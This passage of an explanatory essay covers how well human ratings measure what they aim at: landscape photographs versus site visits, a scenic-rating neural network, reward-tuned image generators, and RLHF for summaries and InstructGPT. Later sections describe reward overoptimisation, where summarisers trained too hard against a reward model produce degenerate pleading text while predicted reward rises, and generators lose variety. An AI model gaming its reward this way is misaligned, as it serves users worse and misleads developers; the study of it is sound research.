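A hiker's ratings on site and from photographs may differ because she sees the photograph differently from the place, or just because she is inconsistent. If she would give the same view a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday, her two sets of ratings can't match very closely, however good the photographs are.

Palmer (2000), in *Reliability of Rating Visible Landscape Qualities*, argues that the reliability of individuals' judgments matters, even though researchers usually average them. He reanalysed data mainly from published studies and found reason for concern about the rating scales that landscape researchers use. So inconsistency could plausibly explain at least some of the hikers' disagreement.

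Psychologists have a standard correction for it. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability on site × reliability from photographs)

Reliability here is the correlation we would get if the same person rated the same things twice under the same conditions. If the on-site and photograph ratings each had a reliability of 0.7, the hikers' average correlation of 0.60 would imply a true correlation of 0.60/0.7, or about 0.86, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumed reliability.

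| Assumed reliability of each set of ratings | True correlation implied by an observed 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |

At a reliability of 0.6, noise would explain all of the disagreement and the photographs would be perfect stand-ins. At 0.9, most of the disagreement would be real. (The 0.86 in the second row matches Stamps's figure only by coincidence, since 0.7 is an assumption.)

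Hull and Stewart's design could settle part of this. The hikers rated the photographs twice, six months apart, so the correlation between those two sets of ratings estimates how reliable the photograph ratings were. If it were about 0.60, the photograph ratings would correlate with the site ratings as well as they did with each other, and there would be little reason to think the photographs caused the disagreement. If it were 0.9, the photographs would be a much more likely cause. Heft's account doesn't give this correlation. To measure the reliability of the site ratings as well, the researchers would have had to take everyone on the hike again.

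Hull and Stewart concluded that "the validity and/or reliability" of photograph ratings was in doubt for many people, which is more careful than Heft's treatment of the individual correlations as evidence against photographs. The distinction between validity and reliability matters because asking each person several times and averaging her ratings can remedy only unreliability. If she reliably responds to something different in the picture than on site, asking again only measures that response more precisely.

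### What a photograph leaves out

Averaging also can't fix an omission that affects every rater in the same way. For example, Hetherington and colleagues (1993) compared ratings of a river at different rates of flow, using still images, silent video and video with sound. According to the Macaulay Institute's review, perceived beauty in the video with sound followed a consistent curve as the flow changed. Still images did not preserve these differences. Silent video gave results similar to the stills, so movement alone was not enough to restore them.

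An analyst who had only the photographs might conclude that flow makes little difference to a river's beauty. That would be a serious mistake if he were advising on how much water a dam should release, and he would not discover it by having more people rate the photographs.

He also could not correct for sound by adding a fixed number of points to every photograph's rating. In 1983 Anderson and colleagues found that the effect of a sound depends on where people hear it. Sounds generally considered pleasant improved ratings of woods and leafy urban places, but not of built-up sites such as city centres, so leaving sound out can change which place people rate highest.

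Framing can also affect some scenes more than others. Nassauer (1983) found that people rated panoramas more highly than ordinary wide-angle slides, but only for scenic landscapes with strong horizontal forms. A narrow frame will therefore understate the difference between a long ridge and a dull field. This fits Hoffman and Palmer's finding that photographs worked less well for scenes that were part of a wider vista.

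How people use a place may also matter. Gyllin and Grahn cite a 1989 study by Brown and colleagues, who found that preferences on site and from photographs differed substantially when people had chosen the area as their campground. The researchers had no definite explanation. One possibility is that campers judged the forest as somewhere to spend the night, and it is hard to tell from a picture whether the ground is dry. Another is that people think better of a place once they have chosen it, in which case the difference would come from the choice rather than from anything missing in the photographs.

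Gyllin and Grahn's own study suggests that the loss can depend on the observer's expertise. They chose six green areas in southern Swedish towns, from a simply planted park to a small wetland. Students and ecologists judged on site how rich in plants and animals, how wild and how varied each area was, and other people answered the same questions online from four photographs of each area. The main difference came from biologists on site, in the areas with the highest ratings. Gyllin and Grahn suggest that biologists know more and can use more of their senses on site. They found the comparison for laypeople too inconclusive to say whether photographs could replace a visit.

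In 2010 Stamps combined studies that compared static images with video, film or virtual reality, and found a correlation of 0.82 between the two. But when Heft and Nasar (2000) showed people either a six-second clip of a turn in a path or a single frame from it for six seconds, people liked looking at the frame more. Heft and Poe later found the same preference for stills. These results can all be true, because people can score stills higher than clips while ranking the scenes in much the same order.

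Computer drawings can lose much more than photographs do. Killeen and Buhyoff (1983) found that people's judgments of landscape slides were associated with their judgments of an artist's sketches of the same landscapes, but not significantly with their judgments of computer-generated drawings. Oh (1994) compared four kinds of simulation, from bare wire frames to edited photographs, and found that only the edited photographs distinguished one landscape's attractiveness from another's. Daniel and Meitner (2001) found low agreement between ratings of forest scenes at different levels of computer rendering. These programs are now very old, and modern renderings look far more like photographs, but even a rendering that matched a photograph perfectly would leave out everything the photograph does.

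### Heft on pictures and places

Heft thinks researchers trusted photographs because they mistakenly believed that seeing begins with a still image. He traces this belief to the early seventeenth century, when Kepler described the image that forms at the back of an animal's eye. If the belief were true, a photograph would supply most of what the eye receives on site.

Heft instead follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people normally see while moving, and that their movement gives them information. A single frame can't show this information. As someone walks through a wood, near trunks slide past faster than distant ones, and whatever was behind each trunk gradually comes into view. A bend in the path leads her to expect something new around the corner, and a peak may suddenly appear. She also knows that her own walking produces these changes.

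He also denies that a photograph is a neutral copy of a view. A photograph stops at a hard edge, while our vision fades towards the sides. The photographer or the manufacturer chose the lens and the exposure. Researchers also nearly always select which pictures to show. Daniel and Boster's random compass bearings solve only the last of these problems.

Heft concludes that much of the research on how people perceive landscapes may instead be about how they perceive pictures. There is some evidence that the two differ. Gyllin and Grahn cite a study by Scott and Canter (1997), in which people who knew the area in a photograph responded differently when asked about the place than when asked about the picture. Heft cites Sun and colleagues (2018), who recorded people's eye movements for a minute as they looked at a Japanese garden or at a slide of it from the same position. People's eyes settled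 on more points in the slide and stayed on each for longer.

But people may look at two things differently and still prefer them in the same order. Missing information matters to a rating only if it would have changed the rating, and Heft's argument about vision doesn't establish how often that happens. His experiment with Poe fits poorly with his argument, because the movement in the clips made little difference to how much people wanted to spend time at a site. Heft could reply that watching a clip is not the same as walking, since the viewer doesn't control the movement. That is true, so the experiment can't show what would happen on a trail, but for the same reason it can't count for much in favour of his broader conclusion.

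He has another explanation for why ratings of photographs and places agree as well as they do. People have seen so many landscape photographs that they may have learned to judge real landscapes by them. That wouldn't make photographs any worse at predicting ratings on site. If visitors judge a mountain by how well it would look on a postcard, a postcard is a good way to predict their ratings of the mountain, but a worse way to predict whether they will enjoy climbing it.

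Heft accepts that photographs are usually reasonable approximations of how a landscape looks from one fixed position, and that we can still learn a great deal from the existing research. His argument is strongest for questions about being in a place or moving through it.

### Virtual reality

A headset restores some of what Heft finds missing from photographs, because the view changes as the wearer turns her head. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Landscape* (2020), researchers at Chiba University in Japan tested how well this works. They took 16 landscape architecture students to 11 places, including a lakeside, a shrine, a mountain path and a station square. Another 21 students sat on a swivel chair in a laboratory and watched panoramic videos of the same places through a headset. Everyone scored each place for beauty from 0 to 10 and rated it on 16 other qualities.

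The average beauty scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups gave the same three places, all natural landscapes, the highest scores. Compared individually, eight of the 11 places showed no significant difference in beauty between the groups, and the other three scored higher on site. The researchers concluded that virtual reality can substitute for a visit when assessing beauty and most of the other qualities.

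With groups of 16 and 21, a difference has to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be significant, so the eight places where the groups "agreed" could include fairly large differences. Because each student experienced the places in only one way, the study also can't show whether anyone would have given the same scores both ways.

The reliability figures again show the gap between groups and individuals. The whole group's average rating had a reliability of 0.84 on site and 0.71 in virtual reality, both above the customary minimum of 0.7. But applying the averaging formula in reverse gives a correlation between two individual students' ratings of only about 0.24 on site and 0.10 in virtual reality. One student's ratings therefore predicted another's poorly, though each student may have been consistent, since people with firm but different tastes would produce the same figures.

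Averaging over places also hid differences in how quiet the two groups found the scenes. The groups did not differ significantly across all 11 places combined, but they did at nearly half of the places taken separately. Presumably some places seemed quieter on site and others quieter in the headset, so the differences cancelled out. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about individual ratings from the combined figure.

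Two other qualities differed even in the overall averages. Students on site rated the landscapes as more unspoiled (3.7 against 3.1 on a six-point scale) and less homogeneous (3.7 against 4.2). A headset may therefore work well enough for comparing the beauty of a lakeside and a station square, but less well for judging how unspoiled the lakeside feels.

Researchers will often choose a method based on its cost. Merlin and Asumang's *A Review of Street Representation Methods for Pedestrian Surveys* compares visits, virtual reality, video, photographs and illustrations as ways of asking people about streets. Its criteria include the effort required of participants. A cheap method that allows many more people to take part gives a steadier average, but it doesn't make any participant's own rating more accurate.

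### Which decisions need only an average

Suppose a forest manager can build only one viewpoint and wants to choose whichever of four sites visitors will like best on average. Photographs are probably good enough for this if the sites are similar in whatever the photographs leave out. If one site has a waterfall, she should take some people there to rate it, because photographs leave out its sound and movement.

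Ratings from photographs that put places in the right order are not enough for comparing a photograph with a real place. Suppose residents rate a proposed park 7 from a picture and the existing park 6 after walking through it. Hull and Stewart's hikers rated 11 of the 12 sites higher from photographs than on site, so the extra point may come from the picture rather than the plan. Showing people photographs of both parks would be safer.

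A planner may instead want to know how many people would dislike a place. Averages can't show this, since a site where everyone scores 5 has the same average as a site where half score 8 and half score 2. The full set of photograph ratings might show it, even if individuals rate a site differently in person. In the example with two raters, each site gets the same pair of scores on site and from photographs, but the raters swap scores. The photograph ratings therefore show how many people dislike site C, but not which ones. If the differences are random errors instead of swaps, the photograph ratings are less helpful, because errors spread the scores out and make some people seem to dislike a site more than they do.

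Ratings of photographs predict ratings on site least well when the decision is about one person. A travel website that recommends a walk because a customer liked the pictures relies on her reaction alone. If she resembles Hull and Stewart's typical hiker, the photograph she prefers out of two will show the place she later rates higher about 70% of the time. For group averages that correlate at 0.86, the figure is about 83%.

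When a developer trains a chatbot on ratings, labellers' random errors can largely cancel out in the reward model, as hikers' errors do in an average. But pooling ratings can't supply information that none of the labellers had, such as whether the advice about the headache worked. The chatbot also answers one person at a time, and a reward that accurately describes the average labeller's preferences may still be wrong about that person's.

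## A neural network trained on ratings of British landscape photographs

Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2017), in *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places*, trained what amounts to a reward model for scenery. Their ratings came from Scenic-Or-Not, a website where visitors score random photographs of Great Britain from 1 ("not scenic") to 10 ("very scenic"). The site uses one photograph per square kilometre, taken from Geograph, a project whose volunteers try to document every square kilometre of the country. Its 217,000 photographs cover nearly 95% of the squares, and by 2017 visitors had submitted over 1.5 million ratings.

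That works out at about seven ratings per photograph, which is little data by Daniel and Boster's standards. A single view chosen by a volunteer represents the whole square, instead of 25 random views, and different visitors rate each photograph. If all seven are lenient, a dull square can get a high score, because an ordinary average doesn't remove the raters' judgment criteria as the SBE does. But the site shows photographs at random, so differences in leniency should add noise without favouring any type of place.

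### Predicting the ratings of new photographs

To find out what visitors liked, Seresinhe and colleagues first fitted a regression, which gives each feature of a photograph a positive or negative weight and adds up the weighted features. Most of the features came from existing image-recognition networks, which estimated how likely each photograph was to show each of 205 kinds of outdoor place and 102 attributes such as "trees". The researchers also included the photograph's colours.

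Valleys, coasts and mountains raised the predicted score most, followed by castles, cottages and viaducts. In built-up urban areas, natural features such as ponds, canals and trees raised it most. Construction sites, industrial areas, hospitals, car parks and major roads lowered the score, but so did grass, athletic fields and the lack of a visible horizon. The researchers suggest that flat grass lowers the score because pictures of it often contain no hills or trees. Residents might still want an athletic field for reasons that have little to do with the view.

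A regression can use only the features that researchers give it, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict ratings directly from the photographs. They started with a network that could already sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a scenic score, and adjusted all the layers to fit the ratings. Starting with a trained network requires fewer ratings than training one from scratch.

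They set aside 20% of the photographs for testing and compared predicted with actual scores using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs of photographs that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. The table also gives the percentage of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| | Regression | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
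| All photographs | 0.544 (77% of pairs) | 0.658 (83%) |
| Built-up urban areas | 0.445 (72%) | 0.590 (80%) |

The network's errors probably account for only part of the missing 17%, because an average of seven ratings is imprecise. If any two visitors' scores correlate at 0.5 and scores roughly follow a normal curve, even a predictor that exactly matched the whole population's average score for each photograph would reach only about 0.77, or 88% of pairs.

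A test on held-back photographs measures how well the network predicts Scenic-Or-Not ratings, but not whether those ratings are valid, because any bias in them also affects the test. Seresinhe and colleagues wanted the network to rate the place rather than the photograph, and they point out that a badly composed picture can still show a beautiful spot. But if raters give higher scores to pictures taken in sunshine, a network that does the same will do better on the test.

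The researchers also applied the network to 243,339 outdoor photographs of London. It gave high scores to many pictures of Hampstead Heath and Richmond Park, and to Big Ben and the Tower of London. These results are reassuring, but they show only that the predictions look plausible. A policy briefing from the researchers' Data Science Lab at Warwick suggests such scores could help to value places without anyone collecting ratings. For that purpose, it matters a good deal whether the original ratings are any guide to what being in those places is like.

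### Health and happiness in scenic places

The same group had already compared the ratings with people's health. In *Quantifying the Impact of Scenic Environments on Health*, Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2015) used people's descriptions of their own health in the 2011 census, grouped by official statistical areas with about 1,600 residents each. They had scenic ratings for 16,907 of England's 32,844 areas. For each one, they compared the number of residents in bad health with the number expected from the residents' ages and genders. They allowed for similarities between neighbouring areas and controlled for deprivation in income, employment, education, housing, crime and living conditions.

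People in more scenic areas reported better health, including when urban, suburban and rural areas were analysed separately. Scenic ratings also explained differences in health better than the amount of green space did. The coefficient for scenic ratings was −0.008, or −0.006 after the researchers added measures of air pollution. If it refers to one point on the ten-point scale, an area that scores one point higher has fewer people in bad health, by about 0.8% of the expected number. This effect is small. In the same model, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of residents with low incomes is associated with an increase in bad health about twice as large.

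The study also doesn't show that scenery improves health. Healthy people with money can more easily move somewhere beautiful, and controlling for an area's overall deprivation only partly deals with this. The study also had to leave out areas without a photograph, which are likely to be small and therefore densely populated.

*Happiness is Greater in More Scenic Locations* (Seresinhe, Preis and colleagues, 2019) got closer to the experience of being in a place. It used data from Mappiness, an iPhone app that asks people at random moments how happy they are and records their location. The data covered 138,407 reports from 15,444 people in England, all made outdoors or in a vehicle. The study compared each person's reports with the same person's reports from other places, so that cheerful people living in scenic areas would not create a false link between scenery and happiness. It also controlled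 for who people were with, what they were doing, the weather and the time of day, and for whether the place was natural, green, rural or well off.

After all these controls, the difference between the lowest and highest possible scenic ratings was associated with a rise of 2.77 points in happiness on a scale from 0 to 100. Listening to music was associated with a rise of 2.3 points, and being with friends with 4.4. Actual places differ by less than the full rating scale, because even the most scenic area averaged only about 8 out of 10. Moving from a rating of 1 to one just inside the top tenth would go with a rise of about 1.1 points.

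The link was stronger in natural places (5.8 points) but also held in built-up ones (2.0 points). It remained when the researchers looked only at weekends and bank holidays, and only at people away from home and work, so being on holiday is less likely to explain the whole effect. The true link may be stronger than these figures, because a few photographs are a rough guide to what someone saw, and random errors of this kind usually weaken a measured link.

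In both studies, the people who rated the photographs were separate from the people who reported their health or happiness, so the results can't come from happy people scoring everything highly. The results are modest evidence that the ratings have predictive validity. But the researchers acknowledge that people may go to attractive places when they already feel happy. The ratings could still help forecast where people will be happy, but a planner who hopes to make residents happier by raising a town's scenic score will succeed only if the scenery is the cause.

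Neither study tested the neural network, since both used visitors' own ratings. A network can predict those ratings fairly well and still miss whatever part of them is related to happiness.

### Image generators tuned on people's choices

A photograph of a valley is a stand-in for the valley, so ratings of the photograph may not measure how much people like the valley itself. This problem mostly disappears with image generators, because the picture is what the user asked for. Developers tune generators on comparisons between pictures. *SPROUT* (2026) explains that these comparisons can come from people, reward models or hand-written rules.

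Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this tuning does to variety. They used several methods to tune the image generator FLUX to score highly on HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to people's choices between pictures. They tested each version on 3,200 written prompts calling for many different faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones (such as dark or black-and-white pictures). In the table, lower scores for faces and higher scores for style, layout and tone mean more variety.

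| Version | Reward | Faces (lower is more varied) | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| Tuned with Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

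The two methods that raised the reward most, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, also reduced variety on every measure. With Flow-GRPO, the score for variety of styles fell by three-quarters. Models trained with either method produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different ones, and gave their usual look to pictures that should have been dark or black and white. SRPO reduced only the variety of tones, but it didn't raise the reward. Chen and colleagues' own method, which tries to correct for the reward model's biases, did well on both reward and variety. They also designed the test, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the comparison.

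Tuning can reduce variety even if every labeller answers honestly. Suppose 60% of users prefer glossy pictures and 40% prefer plain ones. A generator that always makes glossy pictures will please 60% of users. One that makes glossy pictures 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, will please only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training for the highest average score therefore favours making every picture glossy, and users who prefer plain pictures never get one. Labellers can't prevent this, because they compare two pictures at a time and never see the generator's whole range.

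Training can also reduce variety when the reward doesn't come from human ratings. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied a generator whose reward came from software that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. They argue that training concentrates the generator on the kinds of picture that already succeed, so variety should fall as the success rate rises. A version trained without the usual penalty for departing from the original model drew a purple bear correctly, but in a single pale style.

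Chen and colleagues mostly blame biases in the reward model, HPS-v2.1, which they argue scores smooth, glossy pictures higher than people would. If so, some of the loss of variety comes from overoptimisation, and a more accurate reward model would help. But if people's choices themselves reflect something other than what the developer wanted to measure, predicting those choices more accurately would not fix that.

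Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found a similar problem in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated all the pictures, although half were real photographs. Some people ranked the pictures by quality and others by aesthetic preference. Both groups tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, and the tendency was stronger among those ranking by aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.

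Whether this counts as a bias depends on the question. The labellers for one large dataset, Pick-a-Pic, had to click the image they personally preferred, and choosing the prettier face is a valid answer to that. If the developer wants to know which picture is better made, the same choice is a failure of discriminant validity. The distinction matters because reward models learn the tendency. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of faces one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five human-preference models they tested, including HPS-v2.1. The exception was ImageReward, whose labelling instructions stressed fidelity, harmlessness and a match with the prompt. One exception is weak evidence, but it fits the experiment with the two instructions. The researchers also found that generating pictures to score well with these models made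 faces younger and more feminine, and could override a request for an unattractive face.

Pooled taste can conflict with a user's request about more than faces. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures, of the kind an artist might want for satire or to express distress. Reward models often scored a conventionally attractive picture higher than one that matched the prompt. For a prompt describing a badly lit, grainy image, the reward model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that fitted the description and 11.56 to a more polished one that did not.

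HPSv3's developers accepted only labellers who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the labellers' agreement exceeded 95%. These filters make the ratings more reliable partly by excluding people with unusual taste, so the reward is less valid for users who share that taste.

A developer could instead try to predict each user's taste. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset of 70,000 personal ratings and a predictor that can steer a generator towards what one person likes. The predictor is still unreliable when users strongly disagree, which is when knowing the individual's taste would be most useful.

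## Summaries and chatbot answers ranked by hired labellers

Hired labellers may not judge what a developer wants them to judge, as OpenAI found in 2019. Its researchers trained language models on labellers' choices between summaries, and the labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original. The trained models did well by the labellers' standard but rather poorly by the researchers' own.

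Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with much closer supervision of the labellers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to all kinds of requests and produced InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT. The two projects are strong evidence that labellers' ratings can improve a model in ways other people recognise.

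### Teaching labellers to judge summaries

The posts came from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a one-line summary. About two-thirds were about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that faithfully conveyed a post to someone who couldn't read it. They say that the standard was their own judgment, and that they hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The labellers therefore partly stood in for the researchers.

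The researchers recruited labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. New labellers took a paid course in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They also answered labellers' questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements with them in video calls.

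A labeller first read each summary without the post and wrote down what she took it to mean. Then she read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident she was that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

Reading the summary before the post is a clever step, because it briefly puts the labeller in the position of the person the summary is for. She can then check the summary against the post, so nearly everything she needs is on the screen. The task is much closer to rating the goldfish poem than to rating advice about a headache.

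### What 72% agreement means

Two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference between these last two figures is within the margin of error. Both exclude pairs where either person had no preference, which probably raises them slightly. When researchers discussed the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time.

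The rate at which two labellers agree is usually lower than the share who choose the more popular output. If 73% of labellers choose output A, two picked at random will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For two labellers to agree 72% of the time, the typical split has to be about 83 to 17, assuming every pair of outputs is equally hard to judge.

Alternatively, some pairs might have an obvious winner and others might be equally good. If everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, two labellers would also agree 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers would then not raise agreement with researchers, because a majority vote can't improve on coin tosses. With an 83 to 17 split on every pair, it would raise agreement to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement rose from 72% to 77%.

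So pooling seems to have recovered a standard that labellers and researchers shared, but it doesn't show whether an individual labeller would make the same choice again. In practice, the team usually paid for only one judgment per pair because it preferred to cover more pairs.

### Summaries that beat the originals

Labellers preferred the summaries of one of the trained models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

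The trained models wrote longer summaries within the limit, which accounted for some of the gain. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which labellers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own by roughly 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a same-sized model trained only to imitate.

Labellers rated a model's summary above one written by the poster, which might seem suspicious because the poster presumably knew what he meant. Stiennon and colleagues were able to investigate a similar surprise with news articles. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, but gave the news site's own highlights, which researchers commonly used as reference summaries, only 5.54. The labellers had noticed real faults in this standard dataset. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where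 labellers had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points, and found that the highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the article in 10.

Labellers also caught differences that ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, did not detect. ROUGE scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by models trained only to imitate people. On pairs from a model trained on ratings, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

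### Answering other people's requests

For InstructGPT, about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out its models. Customers asked for stories, ideas, translations, summaries and advice. A labeller saw a request and four to nine answers, scored each answer from 1 to 7, marked problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

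Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates had to rank answers much as the researchers did, recognise sensitive text, and write good replies to sensitive requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. The most common nationalities among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%), and three-quarters were under 35.

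The instructions defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, but the priorities changed during the project. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what they really cared about. The labellers were therefore largely applying OpenAI's criteria. The researchers suspect that telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. It wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and only then listed likely outcomes such as the pumpkin breaking.

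Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues then hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers, without the screening test. This group had produced none of the training data, but it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Its members also agreed with each other slightly more often (77%), so the screening hadn't made the first group unusually likely to agree.

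In a similar test of the reward models, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the held-out labellers. Labellers disagreed so often that even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match only about 73% of individual choices if all the disagreement came from pairs that split labellers evenly, or about 84% if labellers disagreed equally often on every pair. The reward models had therefore learned much of what could be learned about the labellers' choices, and most of it carried over to new people.

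### Which kinds of validity the two projects tested

| Check | Result | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Compare labellers with researchers (summaries) | 77% agreement | Convergent validity |
| Adjust for length (summaries) | Preference falls by about 5 points, to about 65% | Discriminant validity |
| Use new labellers (InstructGPT) | About the same preference for InstructGPT | Reliability across people |
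| Ask factual questions that invite common myths (InstructGPT) | More truthful answers than GPT-3 | Convergent validity, for truthfulness |
| Ask the person who made the request | Neither project did this | Representation validity |
| Find out what happened after he used the answer | Neither project did this | Predictive validity |

The new labellers' agreement is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people, and it shows that other hired labellers would make similar choices. But the new labellers came from the same suppliers and worked for the same employer as the original 40, so their agreement does not show that the people who typed the requests would choose similarly.

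A summary's reader needs it to match the post, and a labeller can check that. The InstructGPT labellers, however, judged answers to other people's questions and would not act on those answers themselves. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the customer wanted and to skip requests that were very unclear. Labellers marked about 8% of the training requests as ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that labellers could misjudge what a customer intended.

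The researchers at first also asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They asked instead about visible features, such as violent content. These questions were easier to answer but narrower, because they left out how the answer would be used, for example whether a customer would put it on a website for children.

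The researchers themselves wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of particular labellers, who were doing a paid job under OpenAI's instructions, and that neither the labellers nor OpenAI's customers were necessarily the right source of preferences. The project still clearly showed that people could steer a language model with ratings.

### When the reward rises and the summaries get worse

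Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training optimises too heavily for a reward model's score. They trained a series of summarisers with an earlier version of their reward model, letting some move further than others from the starting model. Labellers then compared each summariser's output with the posters' own summaries.

At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. As training continued, labellers liked the summaries less, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

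Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a new model has moved from the old one. It is 0 when both models produce every text with the same probability. The project's final summarisers had KL divergences of 14 and 18. A summariser with a divergence of 250 described a tenant's complaint this way: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Nearly all the published examples from this model used the same few phrases, and most ended with a plea for help.

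The begging may have come from the training posts, since people who write about their relationships often want advice. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for anything, and added "What should I do?" to them. The smaller of their final reward models scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, while the larger one made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

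Labellers could easily tell that the overoptimised summaries were bad. Their ratings were still valid, but the reward model predicted them incorrectly, so the team could fix the problem by collecting ratings of newer models' outputs and retraining the reward model. This fix depends on people recognising bad outputs, so it won't work where they approve of wrong answers.

### The shape of the curve

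Plotting this curve in detail takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large reward model. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of those comparisons. They could then optimise a chatbot for a high score from a smaller model and check how the result scored on the gold model.

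One way to push is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

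| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its prediction for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

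Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely improved on guessing. A common precaution is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. This had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result might depend on their settings.

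Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though their gold model always ranked the same pair the same way, so inconsistent labelling is not needed to explain it. Because they treated the gold model's judgments as correct, their experiment measures only how far a reward model can depart from its raters' judgments. Any gap between those judgments and what users want would be an additional error.

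*Direct alignment* methods, which train the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem. It is still unclear how the curve depends on the number of ratings, which makes it harder for developers to decide how many to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number without identifying an explicit law for it.

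### Why a reward can be right about most answers and wrong about the best one

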